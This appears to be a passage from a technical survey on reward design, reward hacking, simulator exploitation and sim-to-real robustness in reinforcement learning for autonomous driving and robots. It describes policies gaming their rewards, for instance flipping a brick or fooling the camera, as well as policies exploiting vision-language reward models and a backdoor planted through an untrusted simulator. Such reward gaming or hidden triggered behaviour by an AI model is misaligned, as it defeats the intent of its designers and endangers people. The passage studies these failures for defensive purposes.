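These returns are undiscounted and rest on assumptions about speed and route length where the publications gave none, but the pattern is clear enough to hold under different assumptions. In the seven faulty rewards, the car earns points as it drives for its speed, distance or position, and the penalty for a crash is small or zero by comparison. The CARLA benchmark gave one point per metre. According to the reconstruction by Knox's team, it deducted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car and 2 for leaving the lane beforehand, so driving more than a few metres and then crashing scored higher than staying parked. Parking scores so badly in the task with a motion planner because the reward penalises every second spent below the desired speed.

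Potential-based shaping would rank the crash below parking. The drive that crashes earns 503 points for distance and for speed gained. If those points came from a potential, the last step would subtract all of them, because the crash would end the drive in a state with a potential of zero. Only the penalties of about 2 points would remain. Arriving would also subtract the shaping points, so the designers would have to add a true reward for reaching the destination.

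The route-completion reward from the previous section, with its deliberately small crash penalty, also fails this check, because crashing halfway through the route earns 49 points and staying parked earns none.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

Only the intersection and crowd rewards put the three drives in the right order, with success above parking and parking above a crash. But the right order is not enough. A reward may still make driving worthwhile for a car that crashes far too often. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculate an *indifference point*, the probability $p$ of a successful drive at which driving and parking have the same expected return. If $G$ is the return of a drive, then

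$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{idle}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

A policy that succeeds more often than this scores better than a parked car. To turn $p$ into a distance, note that there are $p/(1-p)$ successful drives for every crash. Each successful drive covers the whole route, of length $L$, and the drive that crashes covers half of it. The distance per collision is therefore

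$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

Take a route of 10 km on which arriving is worth 100 points, parking 0 and crashing −50. One of the surveyed rewards gives the same values for reaching the goal and for a collision, though it also has other terms. Setting $0 = 100p - 50(1-p)$ gives $p = 1/3$, or half a successful drive per crash. The distance is then $(0.5 + 0.5) \times 10 = 10$ km. A car that crashes once every 10 km scores as well as one that stays parked, and a car that crashes once every 11 km scores better. The values 100, 0 and −50 don't look alarming without this calculation. The result also depends on the length of the route; if it were 1 km, a car that crashed once every kilometre would score as well as a parked one.

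The intersection reward gives one point for getting across and takes ten for a collision. The indifference point is 0.83, so driving is worthwhile even if one crossing in six ends in a crash. As the crossing is only 20 metres long, that amounts to a collision every 0.11 km. In the crowd task the collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, and the result is a collision every 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints a crash return of −516 for this task, but its own formula and its final result both require about −2,342.)

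Knox's team compared these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. They estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Such a driver would go roughly 2,000 km between crashes, about 2,000 times as far as even the strictest of the nine rewards requires. The comparison is rough, because the police don't hear of every collision and one of the nine tasks is a racing game, but a gap this large leaves a lot of room for error.

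Now suppose the designers of the 10 km route want driving to score above parking only if the car crashes less than once in a million kilometres. That means 99,999.5 successful drives per crash. With parking at 0 and success at 100, the return of a crash has to be

$$G(\text{crash}) = -99{,}999.5 \times 100 \approx -10\ \text{million}$$

instead of −50.

A crash penalty this large could teach the car never to move, which the small penalty in the route-completion reward was meant to prevent. Even a policy that crashed only once every 1,000 km would score about 99,000 points less per drive than one that stayed parked, so learning could stop long before the car drives well.

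Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think engineers should fix it by changing the training method. If the policy is still too dangerous to drive, a reward that favours parking is correct. Engineers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or add shaping openly and keep it separate from the true reward. A mild collision penalty is not a lasting solution, because the right size depends on the policy's current skill and must grow as the policy improves to keep discouraging crashes. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value during training, so that the policy finishes by learning from the true reward alone.

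They did not test this proposal, and they list a demonstration as future work. That may not be simple, since *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the relationship between the speed of reward changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

Knox's team also proposes setting the penalty by expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $10 to the people in the car, the crash return of −10 million points in the example corresponds to a loss of $1 million, which looks much less extreme.

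Small crash penalties remain in use. In the training reward of *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, reaching the goal earns one point. A collision subtracts a random amount between 0 and 3 points, plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. At 15 metres per second, the largest possible penalty is 4.5 points. With that penalty, driving and parking have the same expected reward when the car crashes an average of once per five route lengths. This assumes that a drive has one goal and ends if the car crashes, and it leaves out the smaller reward terms.

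### Loopholes and trial and error

The loophole check is the only one of the eight that needs a trained policy. When a policy keeps doing something undesirable, the designer compares the return of a drive that includes the behaviour with the return of the same drive with only that behaviour removed. If the undesirable version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the 19 publications. They suspect that the designers had already noticed such loopholes and adjusted the reward.

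All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error. They wrote down a sum of terms, trained a policy, and changed the weights or terms until they liked the result. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads the designers used. Knox's team suspects that designers typically train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, which can expose faults in the reward that the trials did not reveal. If designers later compare several algorithms, the one they used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues see no problem with tuning a separate shaping term, or with changing the true reward when designers realise they want something different.

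A reward with no term for passenger comfort can produce harsh acceleration and braking. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice, which makes the combined effect of the weights harder to judge. Only one of the ten closely examined papers gave its reward, discount factor, time step and end conditions in full. These details change what a reward means. For example, a penalty of 0.1 per step subtracts one point per second if the policy acts ten times a second, but only a quarter of a point per second if it acts every 0.4 seconds.

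### What later reviews found

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same faults in a partly different set of publications. Most rewards added up their terms, so nothing in the formula gave safety priority over progress. Many gave the same penalty for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine of the publications left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context. Some rewarded speed or distance in any direction, even away from the destination.

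The review also describes a car stuck behind an obstacle. If each step of waiting carries a small penalty, the sum eventually exceeds the collision penalty, and ramming the obstacle scores higher than waiting. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls poorly shaped rewards a pervasive problem and notes that experiments compare only a few handmade variants.

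Both reviews object to merging all goals into a single number, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) argues that this loses the order of priorities. The alternative is to rank the goals and compare drives on the most important one first. But a car that put safety strictly above progress would stay parked, because any trip carries some risk. The ranked method that Abouelazm and colleagues discuss avoids a strict ranking by setting a threshold for each goal, but someone has to choose those thresholds by hand, which again means deciding how much risk a trip is worth.

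Apart from the eight checks, Abouelazm's team found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward. They also doubt that people can do all eight by hand, because nobody can list every undesirable behaviour a reward might encourage in real traffic.

Language models now write some rewards. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), for instance, uses them to produce shaped rewards for driving tasks. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill tested such rewards by extending the preference check to 500 simulated drives. They ranked the drives by a known true reward and by the reward the language model had written, then scored how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

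In a highway task where the only aim was a high average speed, the model's reward scored 0.94 when the model was given a realistic description of the aim. When the aim also included safe distances between cars, the score fell to 0.27. With a far more detailed description, it was still only 0.17. The team's own method has a language model propose measurable features, generates made-up pairs of drives from them, collects judgments of which drive in each pair is better, and calculates the weights from those judgments. It did better in most of the tests. But when a language model judged the pairs for the highway task with both aims, the method scored only −0.03 with the realistic description and 0.20 with the detailed one.

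### Faults that the checks miss

The preference and risk checks cover only drives that someone has thought of. A reward function can rank crashing, parking and arriving correctly and still reward a car for stopping on a highway ramp, as in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. Knox and colleagues give a less dramatic example from their own attempt to design a progress term. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half of its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

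Checking the return also doesn't show which policy training will find. In the CARLA experiments, skilled driving correctly scored higher than waiting at green lights, but policies still got stuck waiting. Knox's team also calculated returns without discounting, while most of the surveyed systems used it in training. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash one minute ahead has 0.24% of its full weight. Early in a manoeuvre, a policy may therefore take risks that the undiscounted calculation would rule out.

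Finally, a correct crash penalty has an effect only if crashes occur during training. At 10 steps per second and 10 metres per second, a run of 300 million steps covers 300,000 km. A policy that crashes once per million kilometres would most likely not crash in that distance, and neither would many policies that crash twice as often. Ordinary training therefore gives the algorithm almost no data to tell them apart, however large the penalty is.

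## How robots exploit their rewards and simulators

A robot's reward can fail because it measures the wrong point on an object. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The arm learned to raise the bottom face by flipping the brick upside down, which was easier than the long chain of precise movements needed to pick it up, line it up and let go.

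Suppose both bricks are 4 centimetres tall. The bottom face of the red brick is at height 0 when the brick lies upright on the table, and at 4 centimetres when the brick is either stacked on the blue one or flipped upside down on the table, so this measure is the same for stacking and flipping. The height of the brick's centre would have worked better, since it is 2 centimetres on the table either way up and 6 centimetres on the blue brick.

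Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

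$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The policy then trains on the reward model's output. In a grasping task from OpenAI's announcement of the work, the robot placed its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. The proxy was the view from a single camera, which shows very little about depth. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge distances.

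### When a model judges the robot

Training needs thousands of trials, too many for people to watch. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards for physical robots usually require either a lot of human labelling or brittle handmade formulas. Many developers now use a vision-language model instead, which produces a score from camera images and a written instruction.

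The camera trick also works on vision-language reward models. A Stanford course project, *Investigating Reward Hacking When Using Vision-Language Models as Reward Models (VLM-RMs)*, found that policies exploited the models' poor spatial reasoning to earn high rewards without doing the task. Random camera angles stopped the tricks that relied on perspective, but the researchers expect other loopholes to be easy to construct.

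The score can also change when only the wording of the robot's instruction changes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. The paraphrases swapped single words, changed the sentence structure, or described the goal instead of the action. Rewording alone could change the score for the same motion from failure to success. The problem was worse for paraphrases further from the original wording, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Models trained specifically to score robot motion were much more stable.

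Because of this instability, a developer who tests a reward with one wording of an instruction and trains with another may be training on a different reward than the one they tested. This is not reward hacking, because a policy cannot choose how someone words its instruction.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a policy learning the wrong behaviour from a reward model's scores. The researchers told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Its initial policy succeeded in 17% of runs. They then trained the policy further with PPO, using Robometer, a reward model that estimates the chance of success from eight camera frames. They also tested the resulting policies on a physical arm, without more training.

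| Reward used in further training | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the middle drawer | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

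With Robometer, successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Checking Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have helped much either. On the starting policy's runs, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time. Most failures were easy to recognise because the arm achieved very little, so the overall figure hid the problem.

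Luo and colleagues explain the rise with a standard result about training that rewards a high score but penalises moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under such training changes the probability of each run $\tau$ according to its score $r(\tau)$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. Successful runs had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61, and the remaining 69% of runs about 0.18. If $\beta = 0.5$ and we treat every run as having its group's average score, the formula multiplies the three groups' shares by about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4 before rescaling the total to 100%. Successes rise to 30% and wrong-drawer runs to 23%, which is close to what happened. With gentle training, a type of run becomes more common if it scores above the average of the runs it can replace, so wrong-drawer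 runs can become more common without scoring higher than successes.

A developer can therefore check a reward model before training by running the starting policy a few hundred times, labelling the outcomes and comparing the model's average score for each outcome. In a second task, where the arm had to stack a red cube rather than a decoy, Luo's team used this check to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, training with Robometer raised the share of runs that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the share fell from 18% to zero. Across both tasks, the check was right in all nine studies, and in seven the team made the prediction before training.

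The correction in the last row of the table uses the simulator to put every object that the instruction does not name back where it started after each run, then render the images again. Robometer scores the new images, in which an arm that opened only the upper drawer appears to have done nothing. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed because successful runs also nudge the other drawers. The correction is impractical for training on a physical robot, because resetting the scene and photographing it again after every run would take a great deal of work.

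### When a model writes the reward

Language models write rewards for robots as well as for driving. In a method called Eureka, a model proposes several reward functions as program code, a policy trains on each, and the model revises the best one using statistics from training, so no one has to watch the robot. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used Eureka to train a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. The humanoid threw the package to the target instead.

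Their own method adds a vision-language model that describes what went wrong in videos of the policy. Early on, this method also produced a humanoid that always delivered the package but pushed it with its torso. The revised reward multiplied the credit for moving the package by a measure of contact from both hands, so pushing with the torso earned nothing. Over several such revisions, a rating of how well the behaviour matched the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. But these ratings came from another vision-language model, which could have weaknesses similar to those of the models that Jeung and Luo tested.

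*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) also found that strange behaviour can earn high scores. The paper compares methods in which a model repeatedly rewrites the reward, and two of its authors rated videos of the resulting policies. For walking and crawling by a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the movements were frantic flailing. Two simple hand-written programs, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much. So the loophole was in the benchmark's reward, which people had written, and a better reward-writing model would not have removed it.

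In another task, a simulated care robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Such a force is hard to see in a video, which may be why human ratings of task completion agreed fairly well with benchmark scores in simple tabletop tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but only weakly in care tasks (0.36). There were only two raters, both of them authors, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the examples.

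Rewards written by models can work on physical machines. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system in which a coding model wrote the reward and training plan for a four-legged robot with an arm. On the real robot, the resulting controllers, combined with programs the model also wrote, succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on one task and 16 of 20 on another.

### How training finds errors in the simulator

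Even a well-designed reward can reinforce the wrong behaviour if the simulator calculates physics incorrectly. A simple simulator might treat the ground as a stiff spring that pushes back with 1,000 newtons when a foot sinks in by one centimetre, and update the motion 200 times a second. A half-kilogram foot coming down at 2 metres per second moves one centimetre between updates, so it can be just above the ground at one update and a centimetre deep at the next. The simulator then applies the full 1,000 newtons until the following update, which changes the foot's velocity by 10 metres per second. The foot shoots out of the ground at 8 metres per second, four times as fast as it arrived, which could not happen on real ground.

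Modern simulators handle contact more carefully, but smaller errors remain, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. Its policies include some randomness, so among thousands of simulated robots, a few will stamp at the right moment for an error to push them forward. They travel further than the value function predicted, which gives the stamp a positive advantage. PPO then makes stamping more likely, so the next batch of data contains more of it. The value function also learns that the moments before a stamp lead to higher reward, so PPO reinforces the movements that lead up to it. An error that normal walking would trigger once in 10,000 steps can end up in every stride.

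Comparing the simulator with recordings of normal walking therefore gives little protection, because the simulator may match them almost perfectly and still be wrong in the situations that training will push the robot into.

Idealised motors in a simulator make policies too aggressive. The policy doesn't have to search for this error, because it is present at every step. If the simulated motor instantly delivers whatever torque the policy commands, even at joint speeds where a real motor weakens, training doesn't discourage violent leg movements. Engineers can model the motors more accurately or use domain randomization so that the policy can rely less on any single error.

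*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) documents a case of simulator exploitation involving the legged robot ANYmal. The simulator was a neural network from a published system called the Robotic World Model. It predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and joint commands, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Policies train on imagined runs of 100 steps, which cover two seconds. Singh had the developers' trained network and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the system, trained new simulators on the recording, and tested the resulting policies in a separate, hand-built physics model of the robot. The audit did not use a physical robot.

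Three policies, each trained in a different rebuilt simulator, had imagined returns between 3.79 and 5.13, while a policy trained in the developers' network had an imagined return of 2.07. In the physics model, the first three policies fell in every episode, and the policy trained in the developers' network fell in 10% of episodes.

The recording contained no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falling to learn from, and at most 0.2% of their simulated runs ended in a fall. The policies had also moved into situations for which the simulators had no data. By Singh's measure, the policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recording than those of the developers' own walking policy.

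### When a more accurate simulator gives worse policies

Singh found that choosing a learned simulator by how accurately it predicts recorded motion gives different results depending on how many steps ahead it predicts. Networks trained only to predict the next step from true recorded states had 10% less error one step ahead than networks trained on their own successive predictions. After 100 steps, they had twice as much error, because their training had never included inputs containing their own errors.

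Accuracy over longer periods did not make a simulator reliable either. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, including data from failed policies and random movement, and used them to train new simulators from scratch. One of these predicted new motion better than the developers' network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the developers' walking policy in it, the policy fell in 39% of runs, compared with only 1 of 80 episodes in the physics model.

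In a related simulator, a new policy learned to end each imagined run after one step. The policy was penalized whenever the network's five predictions disagreed, and these penalties outweighed any reward it could get by walking, so ending the run immediately gave the best return.

Singh trained policies in simulators that had themselves been trained from scratch, but every policy fell or stood still instead of walking. Singh attributes this partly to two design mistakes. The training gave too little weight to quantities such as body tilt, and it covered only a tenth to a fifth of the 6 million steps. A team with more computing power might get a different result.

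The audit's first measure of success also had a loophole. Singh ranked nine policies by the training reward they earned in the physics model, and two badly damaged copies of the developers' network came third and fourth because they stood still and never fell. Singh then switched to a score for following the commanded speed and direction, on which standing still earns 0.07 and the developers' policy earns 0.94.

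In the final experiment, Singh gave copies of the developers' network a little more training on data from the physics model and tested 18 of them. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. At each distance, the three copies with the lowest error were among those 13.

Singh wrote down the rules for judging the main comparisons before taking the measurements. The study tested three ways to predict which simulators would produce good policies: the error after 100 steps; the *error growth rate*, or how quickly two almost identical simulated runs drift apart; and the *kinematic residual*, or how far the predicted joint angles disagree with the predicted joint speeds. All the main tests were inconclusive, both for the nine simulators in the earlier study and for the 19 in the final one.

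| Registered question | 9 simulators | 19 simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Does 100-step error rank simulators by their policies? | +0.23 (−0.87 to +0.81) | +0.16 (−0.34 to +0.65) |
| Does the error growth rate rank them better than one-step error? | −0.68 (−1.50 to 0.00) | +0.49 (−0.42 to +1.32) |
| Does the kinematic residual rank them better than eight-step error? | −0.05 (−0.47 to 0.00) | +0.75 (−0.17 to +1.42) |

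The top row gives rank correlations, for which 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The other rows give the difference between two such correlations. The bracketed ranges show the uncertainty, and all of them include zero. Two secondary questions about the 19 simulators also remained unanswered: whether error after 368 steps, or the number of imagined falls, ranks them better than eight-step error does. Some tests of prediction alone were also inconclusive, such as whether the growth rate is better than eight-step error at identifying simulators that stay accurate for 100 steps.

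Singh also ran the developers' policy inside each of the 19 simulators and measured how well it followed its commands. The resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked, and it predicted this better than eight-step error did in a secondary registered test. But this check requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have. All 19 simulators also came from the same network, so the check may only have measured how much each copy had changed.

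All of these simulator errors were accidental, but someone could introduce them on purpose. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, show that a simulator's developer can alter how it responds during training so that policies learn a hidden behaviour. Such a policy works normally until it observes a specific signal, then takes an action the attacker chose. The attacker does not need to see or change the reward. The hidden behaviour carried over to a physical robot, which drove safely through a small test intersection without the signal but crashed into another robot when the signal appeared. Tests that never include the signal are unlikely to reveal the problem, so teams that use someone else's simulator or rented training service also need to know who built it and whether anyone has modified it.

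## Failures when the environment changes slightly

A policy can fail because the real environment differs slightly from the simulated one, even when its reward is sound, it has not exploited any error in the simulator, and no one is attacking the machine. For example, the steering may respond slightly later than it did in simulation, the floor may be softer, or the sun may be lower.

### One step of delay

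Let $x(t)$ be the lane-keeping car's distance from the lane centre at step $t$, in metres, and $u(t)$ its sideways correction in that step:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$$

The policy steers back in proportion to the error, $u(t) = -k\,x(t)$, so training only has to find $k$. In a simulator without delay, each step multiplies the error by $1-k$. The fastest policy has $k = 1$ and removes the error in one step.

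Now suppose that each correction on the real car uses the measurement from one step earlier:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-1)$$

With $k = 1$, a car that starts one metre to the right of the centre has errors of 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. It reaches the centre after one step, but the next correction is still based on the old measurement and moves the car to the left of the centre, so it swings back and forth forever.

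For any $k$ above 1/4, each step multiplies the size of the swings by $\sqrt{k}$. If $k$ is 1.1, they grow by a third every six steps until the car leaves the road. If $k$ is 0.5, they shrink by about 29% per step and the car settles. But in the simulator, $k = 0.5$ only halves the error at each step, so training there selects $k = 1$, which leaves no safety margin because any larger value makes the delayed car diverge.

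Domain randomization changes this choice. Suppose half of the simulated drives have the delay, and the penalty at each step is the square of the error. On long drives, $k = 1$ scores terribly because the swings never stop in the drives with the delay. The best value is about 0.54. With that value, a car without delay keeps 46% of its error after the first step, while $k = 1$ would have removed all of it.

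*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) reports an even thinner margin in a classic problem by the control theorist Doyle, in which a controller must stabilize an unstable system using noisy measurements of only one of its two state variables. A policy search found a controller whose objective value was only 8% above the theoretical minimum. Under this controller, the system became unstable if its response to commands grew by 1.1% or shrank by 3.7%. The theoretically optimal controller tolerated an increase of just 0.07%, and two robots from the same production line could easily differ by more than that.

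In Doyle's problem, adding very strong random disturbances during training made the margin smaller. Such disturbances push on the system from outside, whatever the controller does, whereas an error in motor strength changes the effect of every command. Venkataraman and Seiler therefore multiplied the commands during training by a random factor that varied by up to 40% either way. Widening this range increased the margin but worsened the controller's performance under normal conditions.

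### New towns and new weather

In driving, the change is often in the camera images. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of such changes in *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator of that name. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving, in one town and four kinds of weather, then tested it in a second town and two new kinds of weather.

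For comparison, they trained a network to imitate 14 hours of human driving. They also built a modular system, in which neural networks interpret the camera image and hand-written rules plan the route for a conventional controller. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the goal in time. In the navigation task, the goal could be anywhere in a town without traffic.

| Task and system | Training conditions | New weather | New town | Both new |
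|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, reinforcement learning | 89 | 86 | 74 | 68 |
| One turn, reinforcement learning | 34 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Navigation, reinforcement learning | 14 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Navigation, imitation | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Navigation, modular system | 80 | 94 | 24 | 47 |

The reinforcement-learned policy navigated badly even in the town where it was trained, so its results on straight roads are more informative. Its performance on those roads fell by 3 percentage points in new weather and by 15 in the new town, although routes in the new town were only half as long. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the training, which included several kinds of weather but only one town. They suspect that the policy also generalised poorly because, unlike the imitation network, it was trained without random alterations to its camera images.

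On straight roads, the modular system succeeded in 92% of drives in the new town and 100% in new weather, but only 50% when both changed. Its planning rules and controller were the same throughout, and only perception failed. The image network often could not find the road in the unfamiliar town under difficult weather, and the planning rules did not work without that information. Testing each change separately would have missed this failure almost completely.

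Later researchers have had more variety to train on. The studies reviewed in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* use towns numbered up to ten, and some also vary traffic and weather.

### Moved cameras and moved objects

Many robot arms now use *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them on demonstrations and sometimes fine-tune them by reinforcement learning. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models that did well on a set of simulated household tasks, changing one condition at a time. The table shows the percentage success rates of one model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning and one trained only on demonstrations.

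| Change | RIPT-VLA (reinforcement learning) | OpenVLA-OFT (demonstrations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Background textures | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| Lighting | 87.9 | 85.8 |
| Position of objects, added objects | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| Noise in the images | 73.8 | 76.7 |
| Camera position | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 36.7 | 37.2 |

Moving the camera does not change the movement that the arm has to make, so a failure after the camera moves suggests a problem with perception. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) supports this reading and traces the drop in performance under visual changes mainly to the part of the model that extracts spatial information from images. A small adjustment to the visual features was enough to get state-of-the-art results from new camera angles, which suggests that the rest of the model still worked.

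A different starting pose requires a different movement, and the models seem to have partly memorised their movements. Extra objects on the table only slightly reduced the success of RIPT-VLA and several other models, but moving the target object reduced it a lot. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

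Reinforcement learning may help more with movement than with vision. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations in simulated pick-and-place tasks. In unfamiliar conditions, PPO was considerably better at following the instruction and carrying out the movement, but it did no better than supervised fine-tuning when the images changed. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning lets a policy learn from its own mistakes, but the policy sees new textures only if someone adds them to the training scenes. In the tests by Fei's team, however, the reinforcement-learned model had no advantage even when the starting pose changed. The benefit probably depends on which situations the fine-tuning covers.

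Developers can also train for visual changes directly. In *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026), two models fine-tuned with PPO succeeded in 77.9% and 46.3% of trials with unfamiliar table textures, lighting, target positions and clutter. Additional training objectives raised these figures to 87.0% and 62.9%. The added objectives also helped the first model reach 90% success in familiar scenes in 80 training steps instead of about 240, so training for robustness does not always slow learning.

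### A racing drone that knows its track

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its perception system estimates the drone's position from motion sensors and camera images, using a neural network to find the gates. A separate control policy, trained with PPO, turns this estimate into flight commands.

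Swift's perception system relies on the track looking as it did in training. A change in lighting can make Swift fail, though human pilots cope with it. Kaufmann and colleagues don't report how often this happens. They suggest training the gate detector in more varied conditions.

In simulation, a control policy trained with simple aerodynamics and exact positions completed the track under those conditions. It could not finish a single lap when the simulation included either realistic aerodynamics or position errors measured in real flights. A second policy, trained with domain randomization, failed in the same way, as did a conventional planner.

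Swift's policy finished in every case, with slightly slower laps. It had an advantage because the team had fine-tuned it in a simulator corrected with data from about 50 seconds of real flight, and the test used the same kinds of measured error. When the other methods received the same data on position errors, they got further along the track but still did not complete it reliably. The measured errors depend on the track, drone and sensors, so a new course could require new measurements.

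### How much to randomize

Domain randomization worked much better in *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025), which raced two drones of different sizes around seven gates. External cameras measured the drones' positions, so any failure came from control, not learned perception.

The team first estimated each drone's physical properties from manual flights. They then trained policies while randomly varying these properties by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and one general policy with ranges wide enough to cover both drones. Each policy made three real 12-second flights per drone. The table shows how many gates the drones passed in these flights and in simulated copies of them.

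| Randomization | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |
| General policy | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

Almost nothing in the simulator results predicted that the policy trained with 0% randomization would fail on the real drone. In 1,000 simulated flights of the smaller drone, that policy earned the highest average reward and crashed only 0.6% of the time. As with the delayed car, the policy that did best in the simulator could not tolerate the differences between the simulator and the real machine.

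Random variation of 10% was enough to fix most of this. Increasing it to 30% reduced the average speed from 7.1 to about 6.4 metres per second for the small drone and from 8.7 to 7.0 for the large one. The general policy's wide ranges allowed it to fly both drones, while the specialised policies crashed in almost every simulated flight of the drone they were not trained for. On the small drone, the general policy passed about eight fewer gates per flight than the best specialised policy.

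*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another small drone. With little or no randomization, the drone flew level and stable but held its height less accurately, while too much randomization made control significantly worse. The paper recommends varying mass, inertia, thrust and the motor model by 10% to 20%. This agrees with the racing results, but both studies started from measured values for their drones. If the starting values were bad guesses, a 10% range around them could easily exclude the true ones.

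Bao and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the simulator first and using the remaining uncertainty to set the ranges for random variation. They also describe widening the ranges gradually during training, so that the policy learns the basic task before it faces the hardest conditions. Even then, random variation prepares a policy only for conditions that training is likely to sample, so it gives limited protection against someone who searches for the worst case.

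### Physics that the simulator leaves out

Wider ranges are no help if the simulator has no setting for what differs. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, explain this limit with the equation for a robot's motion. When engineers change the simulator's parameters $p$, the effect is the same as adding an extra torque, or turning force, at the joints:

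$$\bar{M}\ddot{q} + \bar{C} + \bar{G} + \bar{\tau}_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{policy}} + \tau_{\text{extra}}(s;\,p)$$

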